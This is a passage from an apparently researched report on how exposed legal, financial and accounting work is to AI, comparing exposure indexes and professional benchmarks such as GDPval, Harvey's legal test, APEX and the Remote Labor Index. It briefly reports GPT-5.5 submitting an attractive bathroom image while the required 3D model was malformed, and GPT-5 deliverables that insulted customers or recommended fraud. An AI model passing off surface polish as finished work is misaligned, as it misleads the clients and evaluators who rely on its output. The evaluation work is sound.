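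Using simulations, Wan and colleagues found that a chatbot could save at least 25% of the time on half or more of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. Under a conventional rubric updated for current models, the share of occupations was 68.7%. For taking restaurant reservations, the estimated saving was 80% to 100% under the rubric but less than 25% in the simulation, partly because the chatbot couldn't update the restaurant's booking system. Across all tasks, physical work was the most common obstacle. Live conversation, private data and companies' own systems also limited the savings.

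These detailed estimates are a language model's guesses about work that nobody timed. The simulation also considers only chatbots, although agents can now operate other software for the user. Some of the obstacles it identifies, especially the lack of access to companies' systems, may therefore disappear sooner than others, such as the need for physical work or conversation.

### A 2026 index and its national counts

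In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues measured how much the number of exposed workers depends on choices like these. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. The researchers kept the halving test but updated the hypothetical AI system. A task is E1 if an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's own access is enough to meet the test. E2 covers tasks that need custom links to a firm's systems or data.

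The models rated every task twice. In one round they received only the rubric and a description of the job and task. In the other they also received up to five passages from news or research, six facts about the occupation's working conditions, and instructions to break the task into steps and classify it by the steps that take most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues call these additions "context". They then combined the seven ratings in two ways, either as a plain average or with weights chosen to match observed Claude use as closely as possible, which they call "calibration".

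The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Both versions of the new index include context.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | New index, plain average | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index counts from 8.6 million to 45.0 million workers as exposed, or about 7% to 34% of the total, even though all of these figures come from the same ratings. It counts more workers than the 2023 ratings do if it gives no credit for missing software, and far fewer if it gives full credit. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the classes that need extra software or vision, while the newer models put 12% to 24% there. Most of the newer models also put more tasks in E1.

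Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence can settle the right credit, because the choice depends on the purpose of the index. That seems right, but some purposes favour particular values. A low credit suits the question of whose work AI could speed up now. A higher credit makes more sense for the question of whether assistance will give way to automation, which concerns later years, when firms may have built much of the missing software. Even full credit leaves out what future models might do with tasks now in E0.

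Adding context also cut the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, from 69.0 million to 39.0 million on the plain average at half credit. Many occupations score close to the cut-off, so a small change in their scores moves millions of workers across it. The design doesn't show whether the articles, the facts about working conditions or the step-by-step instructions caused the drop.

Calibrating the weights to usage data favours whichever model gives the lowest ratings, because only 7.6% of the tasks have any observed use under Anthropic's formula. That model, Qwen3, receives about half the total weight. Calibration also favours the kinds of work that Claude's users do. At the 0.5 cut-off, the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers classed as exposed falls from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5% under the calibrated index, while the share of the highest-paid fifth rises from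 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the plain average for describing what AI can do.

The new ratings predict which tasks people bring to Claude better than the 2023 ratings do. One test uses pairs of tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed in 2023, where one task has observed use and the other doesn't. The 2023 scores rank the used task higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The new versions do so 64% to 67% of the time, so they still get about one pair in three wrong.

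When both give half credit for missing software, the calibrated index ranks occupations much as the 2023 ratings do, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When neither gives any credit, the correlation falls to 0.54. Exposure scores are therefore more useful for comparing occupations than for counting exposed workers, and even the comparisons depend partly on the size of the credit. The seven models are much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they rated. Mouchel and colleagues say the next step is for people who do the jobs to check a random sample of the ratings.

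### What exposure scores leave out

A task gets the same rating under the halving test whether AI halves the time it takes or does it alone. The first accountant in the earlier example spends 70% of the time on E1 and E2 tasks. With the necessary software, AI would save 35% of the accountant's hours if it halved the time on those tasks, and 70% if it did them without help. Beta is 0.55 in both cases, although the first is assistance and the second is automation.

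Time savings below 50% don't count toward the score. If a chatbot saved 45% of the time on every task in a job, the job would score 0, and if it saved 50%, the job would score 1. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with observed Claude use are rated E0 in the calibrated index. Mouchel and colleagues explain that most of these tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping, but that most of the time is spent on something else.

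The ratings also assume equal quality without testing it. A rater who puts contract drafting in E1 assumes the client would accept the draft, without seeing the model's errors or how long a lawyer takes to find them. Measures of observed use don't test quality either, because they count a conversation whether or not the answer was good.

The scores also treat tasks as separate, so they miss the extra time that can be saved when AI does several steps in a row. An average score doesn't show whether exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, and Hampole and colleagues found that this concentration matters for labour demand. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may never appear in a task list. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the lists don't represent how people really work.

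Finally, exposure doesn't show whether anyone will adopt the technology. Of the tasks on which Wan and colleagues predict savings of at least 25%, 79.4% have little or no observed Claude use. Firms may be slow to adopt AI, workers may use other products, or the predicted savings may be too high, and we can't tell from this figure alone which explanation matters most. Workers' preferences may also slow adoption. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Shao and colleagues, covering 1,500 workers and 844 tasks, that identified tasks workers don't want automated even where AI could do them. The effect of those preferences depends on who decides, since an accountant in sole practice can refuse a tool but a junior employee usually can't.

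## What the estimates say about legal, financial and accounting work

Most exposure measures place legal, financial and accounting work well above the average for all jobs. They rank the professions differently, with lawyers near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another.

### Scores for six professions

The table compares the ratings that GPT-4 made for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023 with the calibrated index that Mouchel and colleagues published in November 2026. Both give half credit to tasks that need extra software. A figure marked "group" is the average for the job's official occupational family.

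The last column draws on narrower measures. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026) counted the AI start-ups whose products could do some of an occupation's work. The economist Gad Levanon notes that the older method based on abilities, whose commonly used scores date from 2021, rates managers, analysts and lawyers among the most at risk. International Business Times UK reports that financial analysts rank among the most exposed occupations on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which uses records of Claude use from 2025. The Indian think tank CSEP lists scores from an informal ten-point scale by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

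| Occupation | 2023 ratings | November 2026 index | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.49 (group) | 0.60 (group) | Among the highest on abilities; about 0.05 out of 1 for start-ups |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 | – |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.52 (group) | 0.55 (group) | 8 out of 10 on Karpathy's scale |
| Tax preparers | 0.52 (group) | 0.55 (group) | – |
| Financial analysts | 0.52 (group) | 0.55 (group) | Among the highest in observed Claude use |
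| Bookkeeping clerks | Office support group | Lower than in 2023 (group) | General office clerks: 9 out of 10 on Karpathy's scale, highest of all for start-ups |

Accountants and tax preparers score far higher if tasks that need software not yet built count as fully exposed. On that measure, GPT-4 rated accountants and auditors as 100% exposed in the 2023 study, and the human raters gave tax preparers the same score.

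Estimates also vary more for jobs with higher average exposure scores, according to a paper from the investment firm Apollo (2026) that compares studies of occupations including lawyers and accountants. This is partly because no score can fall below zero, so an occupation's average can be close to zero only if nearly all the studies give it a low score.

### What the 2026 index changes

Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index lowers the average score across 923 occupations from 0.345 to 0.245. Of the 22 official occupational groups, only two, legal work and business and financial work, score higher than in 2023.

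The group averages count each occupation once, however many people work in it. The legal group has only seven or eight occupations, so the rise in the paralegal estimate from 0.53 to 0.86 accounts for roughly two-fifths of the group's rise. The business and financial group is larger and includes market research analysts, whose estimate rose from 0.50 to 0.89. This group's small rise is therefore weak evidence about accountants, tax preparers or financial analysts.

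Paralegals' ratings probably rose because the raters imagined a much better AI system. The weak chatbot of the 2023 ratings would have needed extra software for most legal research, while the 2026 agent can look up the law and read long documents without it. The agent also removes the need for extra software when helping lawyers prepare briefs and file appeals, or helping judges read pleadings and motions. Mouchel and colleagues also changed the raters and the instructions, so they can't isolate the effect of the better system.

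For example, suppose that a paralegal spends 10% of their time on unexposed tasks in both years. A score of 0.53 then means that a chatbot alone could halve the time spent on tasks that make up 16% of the job, while doing the same for another 74% would require extra software. With a score of 0.86, those shares are 82% and 8%.

| Credit for missing software | Score in 2023 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
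| None | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Half | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Full | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By these figures, the share of the job that AI could eventually reach was as large in 2023 as in 2026, but in 2023 most of it still required software that had yet to be built.

The real mix may differ, but with a score of 0.86, tasks that score zero can take up at most 14% of the estimated time. That seems low, perhaps because O\*NET's task lists leave out much of paralegals' daily conversation with other people.

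Records of Claude use support the upward revisions better than the downward ones. Among tasks that GPT-4 had classed as needing extra software, Claude use appears in 26.2% of those that the new index raised to direct exposure, compared with 13.6% of those that stayed in the class. Tasks that the index lowered to unexposed have almost the same share as those that stayed, at 12.5%. The check isn't fully independent, because Mouchel and colleagues had fitted the index to Claude use.

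Press coverage may also have raised the legal and financial scores. The models used passages from 47 news outlets and from research abstracts, which describe AI in offices far better than AI in physical work. Mouchel and colleagues warn that the news coverage may be promotional.

The exposure estimate for court reporters, who make the official record of hearings, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Their work turns speech into text, which may be why GPT-4 rated nearly all of it as directly exposed. The newer models judged each task by its most time-consuming part, which for a court reporter is presumably attending the hearing, and a chatbot can't shorten that. The fall doesn't lower the legal average, because US statistics class court reporters with media workers.

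The new score is a poor predictor of whether courts will keep employing court reporters, because it is based on whether AI helps a worker finish sooner and can miss cases in which AI replaces the worker. A court that records its hearings and transcribes them with software may need no reporter in the room, even though hearings last as long as before.

### Which tasks are exposed

For lawyers, Mouchel and colleagues score preparing briefs and appeals at 1 and presenting cases to judges and juries at 0. The other entries in the table below apply their 2026 definitions to typical tasks in each profession and are illustrations, not published ratings.

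| Profession | A general AI agent could halve the time | The agent would need links to a firm's own systems | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Preparing briefs and appeals | Searching the firm's archive of past cases | Presenting cases to judges and juries |
| Paralegals | Summarising records; researching statutes | Updating exhibits in the firm's case database | Listing the contents of a dead client's house |
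| Accountants and auditors | Comparing a budget with actual costs in a spreadsheet | Reconciling accounts across several company databases | Inspecting cash and inventory |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Checking an exported ledger for mistakes | Matching invoices to orders as they arrive | Taking cash to the bank |
| Tax preparers | Completing a simple return from typed figures | Collecting figures from employers' payroll systems | Interviewing a client in person |
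| Financial analysts | Valuing a listed company from its public accounts | Valuing a company from its internal sales records | Visiting a company's factory |

The boundary between the first two kinds of task depends on the employer. An agent that uses the worker's login might match invoices without further software at a small business that keeps its books online. At a company with an old in-house system, the agent would need custom software to connect to that system. O\*NET has one entry for bookkeeping clerks at both, so a single score for them averages over very different workplaces.

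Wan and colleagues found that this obstacle was among the main limits on time savings. Employers can remove it by buying the links and granting access, but client confidentiality makes this slower in law than in many other businesses.

The unexposed tasks range from arguing before a jury to carrying cash to a bank. They differ in difficulty, but the time they take depends on another person or a physical place. Mouchel and colleagues see the same pattern across all occupations. Many tasks whose rating fell to unexposed involve reporting, announcing or explaining something to people in real time, such as a phlebotomist telling a patient how a blood test works. Others involve inspecting sites, negotiating live or presenting in person, and the researchers' sources contain no record of an AI system being used for these.

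The same piece of work can include tasks that AI speeds up and tasks that it doesn't. AI may help a lawyer prepare an argument in a tenth of the time, but a one-hour hearing still takes an hour. In a matter with 20 hours of preparation and 5 hours of hearings and meetings, the lawyer's time would fall from 25 hours to 7. Hearings and meetings would then take up over 70% of the time instead of 20%.

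Some of these tasks may be less secure than their scores indicate. All seven models rated interviewing people and keeping track of their answers, a task of statistical assistants, as unexposed. Yet people use Claude for it, perhaps to write questions or organise the replies. A tax client who is happy to answer typed questions about deductions doesn't need a person to ask them, so whether tax preparers keep the interview depends on clients' preferences, which the ratings don't measure.

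Legal responsibility has little effect on the scores. A task counts as unexposed if the main constraint is that someone must officially sign off in person. But an auditor may take only seconds to sign an opinion after weeks of work, and the score depends mostly on whatever takes the most time. The argument for keeping people because errors can have serious consequences depends largely on that signature, so a high exposure score is weak evidence against it.

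### What start-ups target

Fenoaltea and colleagues wanted a measure closer to what companies will sell. They took 958 AI start-ups that Y Combinator, an American investor in young companies, had funded by March 2024. For each start-up and occupation, they asked the language model Llama 3 whether the start-up's product could help directly replace humans in some of the occupation's tasks. An occupation's score is the number of start-ups for which the model answered yes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

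General office clerks scored highest, and data scientists and market research analysts were also near the top. Lawyers scored about 0.05 and database administrators about 0.8, although the two occupations need similar reasoning abilities and have almost identical scores on the ability-based measure. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the ethical and technical difficulty of automating legal work. Among jobs that score highly on the ability-based measure, those targeted by few start-ups are more likely to require skills such as judgement. Critical thinking is crucial in about 65% of them, compared with 25% of the heavily targeted jobs.

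Fenoaltea and colleagues expect AI to assist people in jobs with high ability scores and few start-ups, and to replace people more often in those with high scores and many start-ups. That would mean lawyers keep their work longer than office clerks. The researchers found similar results with a stronger language model and with 830 European start-ups.

Counting start-ups has drawbacks, however. A company that sells to every law firm in the country counts as one match, the same as a company with three customers. The office clerks' job description is also so broad that many products fit it, including one for planning corporate events. Because the data end in March 2024, they leave out the AI agents that companies have developed since. If few start-ups had targeted lawyers by then because the models were too unreliable for legal work, lawyers' score could rise quickly as models improve.

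The study does not directly support a high score for financial analysts, since the analysts it ranks near the top work in market research. It does rank finance and insurance among the industries that start-ups target most, but an industry's score averages over all its staff, including its many clerks.

### The international index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, refined its global index of AI exposure in 2025 with NASK, a Polish research institute. The index draws on 29,753 tasks and a survey of 1,640 people, according to *ILO Global AI Exposure Index*, an entry in Empirical Economics of AI's directory of datasets. The ILO found that clerical occupations, which it defines to include accounting and bookkeeping clerks, remain the most exposed. Exposure had also risen in some professional and technical jobs already done largely on computers. About a quarter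 of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category.

The ILO index and the start-up study both rank clerks first. In Mouchel and colleagues' index, office support is one of the groups whose score fell furthest below the 2023 ratings, but that doesn't show that bookkeeping clerks' work has become safer. The group also contains receptionists and postal workers, whose jobs depend on being in a particular place, so bookkeeping clerks could score well above its average.

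### Why the measures disagree

The measures give lawyers such different scores because they are based on different things. Lawyers rely on reading, writing and reasoning, at which AI has improved quickly, so the ability-based measure puts them near the top. Their time-based score is more moderate because AI could speed up research and drafting but not hearings. The measure based on start-ups depends on which products they can sell, and until 2024 few of them offered to replace lawyers.

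In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics ranks 831 occupations on three measures of what AI could do and two of observed use. For each occupation, it takes the middle rank of the first three and the midpoint of the other two, then uses both results to sort occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top category.

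This procedure limits the influence of any one unusual score, but it also hides disagreement among the scores. Suppose lawyers ranked above 95% of occupations on abilities and above 75% and 60% on the two time-based measures. The agency would use 75%, and a reader would not see the other two figures. The categories also compare occupations only with one another, so the ranking would stay the same if AI became able to do twice as much in every job.

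Data on observed use have a further weakness for these professions, because they come from general chatbots. Claude's records don't cover the use of contract tools or accounting software features that run on another developer's model. The agency's second source is Microsoft's Copilot, another general assistant. Mouchel and colleagues say that data from a single platform may understate AI use among workers who rely on specialised services, and they give legal professionals as an example.

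The AI use missing from the data may also be more or less automated than the use they include. Suppose lawyers have AI review 1,000 contracts, 200 of them in Claude and 800 in a specialised tool. They hand over 50 of the Claude reviews completely and work through the other 150 with the model's help. In the specialised tool they hand over 600. The automated share would be 25% in Claude's records but 65% across all 1,000 contracts, so Anthropic's formula would give the task a score of about 0.63 instead of 0.83. The error could run the other way if the specialised tool required a lawyer to approve every clause.

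Chat records and surveys also describe work at different levels of detail. A lawyer who asks Claude to shorten a paragraph might say in a survey that AI helped to prepare for trial, while the chat record shows only editing. Apollo argues that Claude's records therefore understate how widely people use AI, and treats them as a lower bound. That seems right for how many legal and accounting tasks people use AI for, but a lower bound on use doesn't show what share of that use is automation.

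### What high exposure leaves open

The paralegals' score of 0.86 is compatible with every position in the dispute. People who expect assistance to be temporary can point out that a general AI agent could already halve the time that most of the job takes. Those who see jobs as bundles of tasks can reply that the remaining work with clients and witnesses may depend on knowing the documents. And the score doesn't measure how often mistakes get through, because raters assume that quality stays the same.

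The number of paralegals that firms need could vary just as widely. The hypothetical paralegal spends 82% of working time on directly exposed tasks. To keep all such paralegals busy, a firm would need about 1.7 times as much work if AI halved the time those tasks take, and about 5.6 times as much if AI did them alone.

Official forecasts don't follow exposure closely either. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the government's top exposure category, but TechInformed reports that the government expects the number of representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and the number of developers to grow by nearly 4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* gives older forecasts of 5.2% growth for lawyers by 2033 and only 1.2% for paralegals, though AI could cut the time both spend reviewing documents.

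These forecasts can't refute predictions of rapid automation, because the agency's method largely assumes it won't happen. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that productivity will grow roughly as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. It adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing, and says its methods probably wouldn't work if technology advanced much faster than before.

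The scores are more useful for seeing who within a profession is most vulnerable. In law, the directly exposed tasks include research, summaries and drafts, which lawyers often delegate to paralegals and junior colleagues. Arguing in court is not exposed, but paralegals generally may not do it. If AI takes over the exposed work, a law firm could need far fewer paralegal hours while its senior lawyers remain busy. In accounting, bookkeeping clerks would similarly be more vulnerable than the auditors who inspect stock and question staff.

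## Whether AI can complete professional work without help

Exposure scores are based on the assumption that AI's work is good enough to use. Tests on whole deliverables, such as a brief or a set of accounts, check that assumption, and each position implies different results. If assistance is a temporary stage, the share of deliverables that a professional would accept should rise towards the point where nobody needs to check them. If people stay because errors are costly, AI should soon get most of each deliverable right, while the share with no mistakes stays much lower. If people stay because jobs are bundles of tasks, AI may do well on work that someone has already specified and worse when it has to find out what the client wants.

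### GDPval

OpenAI introduced the best-known of these tests, GDPval, in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. The professionals estimated that the average task takes about seven hours.

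OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. For these, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The models received all the context in one prompt and had one attempt. The experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases.

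The occupations include lawyers, accountants and auditors, and financial analysts, but not paralegals, bookkeeping clerks or tax preparers. Patwardhan and colleagues show results by occupation only in a chart and give no separate figures for the three professions. In some occupations every model scored low, and in others models nearly matched the experts. With only five published tasks per occupation, a score for lawyers alone would be unreliable.

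These 2025 scores are out of date. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was out by early 2026, matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. That seems to be the newest published result from human graders. OpenAI announced a much stronger model in September 2026, but the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leaves GDPval out of its table of professional tests.

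Other companies still use the tasks, but their scores measure different things. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points on a chess-style rating scale that sets a reference model at 1,600. That gap means a judge should prefer its work to the reference model's about 82% of the time, but it doesn't show whether a client would accept either model's work.

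*APEX Benchmarks*, an overview from Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks and 75.8% on 132 new ones. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material similar to the public ones. The overview doesn't explain the scoring, so neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's.

### Why the last check matters so much

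An AI deliverable that beats an expert's saves surprisingly little time if an expert has to check it. In GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, and 404 minutes to produce one themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets a model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

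GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expert worked only 1.12 times as fast as without it. By the same formula, a success rate of 70.9% would make the expert about 1.75 times as fast. Even a 100% success rate would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review still takes 109 minutes. If nobody reviewed the work, the task would take a ninetieth of the time the expert needs alone. Most of the possible speedup therefore comes from dropping the review, which would turn assistance into automation.

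The calculation is somewhat biased against AI because it leaves out the time firms already spend reviewing people's work. A partner who would have reviewed an associate's memo spends no extra time reviewing a model's memo instead.

Some of the errors would be serious. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had been judged worse than a professional's. These experts most often found the work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that was catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 2% were catastrophic. If GPT-5.2's losing deliverables were rated the same way, the figures would be about 8% and 1%, and few law firms would send out work unread at those rates.

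GDPval's prompts also include information that professionals often have to find out for themselves. The benchmark excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. This result gives some support to the bundle argument, though the model is now more than a year old.

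### Legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, set a stricter standard in its Legal Agent Benchmark. An AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce finished work, such as a memo or a contract with tracked changes. Lawyers have written a list of requirements for each task, and the agent completes the task only if it meets all of them. In one task, the agent reviews the contracts of a company that is for sale and reports which ones a change of owner would affect. The task has 57 requirements, covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. In a post quoted by Clawdbytes (2026), Harvey says that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

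Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results from 19 November for 120 unpublished tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, meeting 96.3% of the requirements but completing only 27.1% of the tasks.

Both figures can be true because small failure rates add up over many requirements. The table shows how they would add up on a task with 57 requirements if the agent had the same independent chance of meeting each one.

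| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number missed | Chance of meeting all 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 96.3% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 94% |

An agent that improves from 90% to 96.3% accuracy on each requirement has removed almost two-thirds of its errors, but it still fails nearly every such task. At 99%, it completes more than half of them. Low scores on Harvey's test are therefore weak evidence that AI is far from working alone, and the scores could rise quickly. But the table also supports the argument from costly errors, because an agent must get each requirement right 99.8% of the time to complete nine in ten such tasks.

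The strict rule also magnifies grading mistakes. AI models grade the work, and if a model wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied requirements, a flawless report would fail the 57-requirement task 44% of the time. Harvey has since removed 17 requirements from the test that no agent could satisfy. The leaderboard has no score for human lawyers, so nobody can tell from it how often a good associate would meet every requirement.

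A list of requirements can also miss errors that its writers didn't expect. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three AI judges also compare each deliverable with the source documents, and a task scores zero if the work contains a made-up statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the requirements, more than any other leading model, but made 1.68 such statements per task and scored only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which has its own legal search index, met 94.4% of the requirements but made only 0.03 such statements per task, and it came first with 20.8%. A law firm would probably prefer Astra even though it meets fewer of the listed requirements.

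Scores have risen quickly, partly because of corrections to the test. In June 2026 Harvey reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed a record 13.3% of tasks, up from the best model's score in November. In the same month, Fable 5 scored 93.4% on Harvey's older BigLaw Bench, which uses different tasks and doesn't have the all-or-nothing rule.

Negotiation may be harder than producing a document. RedlineBench tests models on contract negotiations in which the two sides take four alternating turns, and the best score in Mercor's overview is 49.5%.

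### Banking and accounting

On financial work, AI agents sometimes score nearly as high when only fully correct tasks count as when they get partial credit. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests agents on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using simulated projects with documents, spreadsheets and email. In Mercor's September ranking, *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 77.1% with partial credit and got 71.3% of tasks entirely right.

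In one sample task, the agent must change two assumptions in a merger model and report eight resulting percentages, each to two decimal places. An agent that handles the model correctly will usually get every figure right, and one wrong assumption will make several figures wrong. If errors in the eight figures were independent, an agent that got each right 77% of the time would get all eight right about one time in eight. Agents may therefore produce wholly correct financial models sooner than wholly correct legal memos, in which every issue is a separate chance to fail.

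The first results for APEX-Agents were much lower. In January 2026, the best model completed 24.0% of tasks, with top scores of 27.3% in banking and 25.9% in law, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026). By November, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max completed 59.1% on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. With partial credit, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists top scores of 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. Mercor has halved the number of tasks since January, which may explain some of the rise.

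The tasks are also smaller than the job titles suggest. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports an average of about four requirements per task, and the expected output is text in 206 of the 240 tasks and a file in the other 34. This helps explain why models do much better on its legal tasks than on Harvey's.

*Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* describes a test closer to a banker's assignment. Agents had to produce a consistent set of financial models, slides and reports for requests that took bankers up to eight hours to complete. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is several generations old, succeeded 33.8% of the time.

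To test AI on accounting, Mercor built ten simulated businesses, each closing its books for the month. The agent gets a short request without a list of files or a method, and has to find the evidence in accounting software, spreadsheets and bank statements. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Gemini 4 Argon ranks first, meeting 71.5% of requirements on average. In July, Mercor (2026) had reported a best score of 56.4% on a different set of tasks. The increase suggests that finding information in untidy records isn't a fixed barrier to AI. However, these files contain everything the agent needs, while a real bookkeeper often has to ask somebody for missing information.

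Full completion is still rare. In July, 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model, and Mercor says that the best models now complete only a small share at the first attempt. Some failures are minor. In a sample that Mercor publishes, the answer correctly gave two account balances as $0.00 but failed the requirement to report the difference between them, which is also $0.00. Bookkeeping is a likely candidate for early automation, so the low completion rate is among the better evidence that people are still needed. Mercor doesn't publish a separate score for tax work.

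Mercor's accounting test also measures consistency by having every model attempt each task eight times. Mercor finds that with more attempts, models solve more tasks at least once but fewer every time. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would almost certainly solve a task at least once in eight attempts, but would have only a 6% chance of solving it all eight times. A firm can benefit from repeated attempts if it keeps a reviewer, but without one it needs the agent to be right every month.

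The table compares the leading model's results under the two kinds of scoring.

| Test | Date of results | With partial credit | Wholly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal tasks, run by Vals AI | November 2026 | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Harvey's legal tasks with a check for made-up statements, run by Artificial Analysis | Late 2026 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| APEX-Agents, banking only | September 2026 | 77.1% | 71.3% |
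| APEX-Agents, all three professions | November 2026 | 84.2% | 59.1% (another model, in a separate run) |
| APEX-Accounting | November 2026 | 71.5% | A small share |

AI scores higher on legal work than on banking under partial credit, but lower under full credit. Partial credit is a reasonable guide to how useful AI is to a professional who will finish the work, but the last column matters more for whether AI can work alone.

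### Freelance projects and automated judges

The Remote Labor Index measures how often a reasonable client would accept AI's work on freelance projects. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240 of them. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median of 11.5 hours of work and a $200 price per project. Three human evaluators compare AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of them judge AI's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit.

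The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 it had risen to 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports for Claude Fable 5. The July figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current rate could well be higher.

The index is a poor proxy for law or accounting because it consists mostly of design work, such as 3D models, architecture, graphics, video and audio. Many of the agents' failures were visual, such as amateurish images, videos cut short or a house drawn differently from one view to the next. Early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to what paralegals and analysts do. The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client.

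Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do the grading. It opens the tested model's deliverable and the human's, then judges whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers tuned the agent so that its verdicts on four earlier models matched the 3.3% acceptance rate that human evaluators had found. They then applied it to two newer models.

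| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. The researchers think this is because judging such work requires the same skills that agents lack when they produce it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it, but the 3D model itself was malformed. A judge that doesn't open and inspect the 3D model will miss the problem.

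This kind of error distorts trends in particular. Human evaluators found that success rose about 2.5-fold between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, while the automated judge would have reported a sixfold rise. Relying on a judge that was accurate a year earlier could badly mislead someone estimating how soon AI will work alone.

Legal and accounting tests are less vulnerable, since memos and figures are easier to inspect than 3D models, and a list of specific requirements leaves the judge less to decide. Mercor says that its accounting judge agrees with experts 97% of the time. But a task has about 15 requirements, and if the judge and an expert disagreed independently on each one, they would agree on all 15 in only about 63% of tasks. In GDPval, where graders judge the work as a whole, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of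 the time, so for some work there may be no exact success rate to measure.

### Longer tasks and the pace of automation

How much work people can hand over to AI also depends on whether its success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work.

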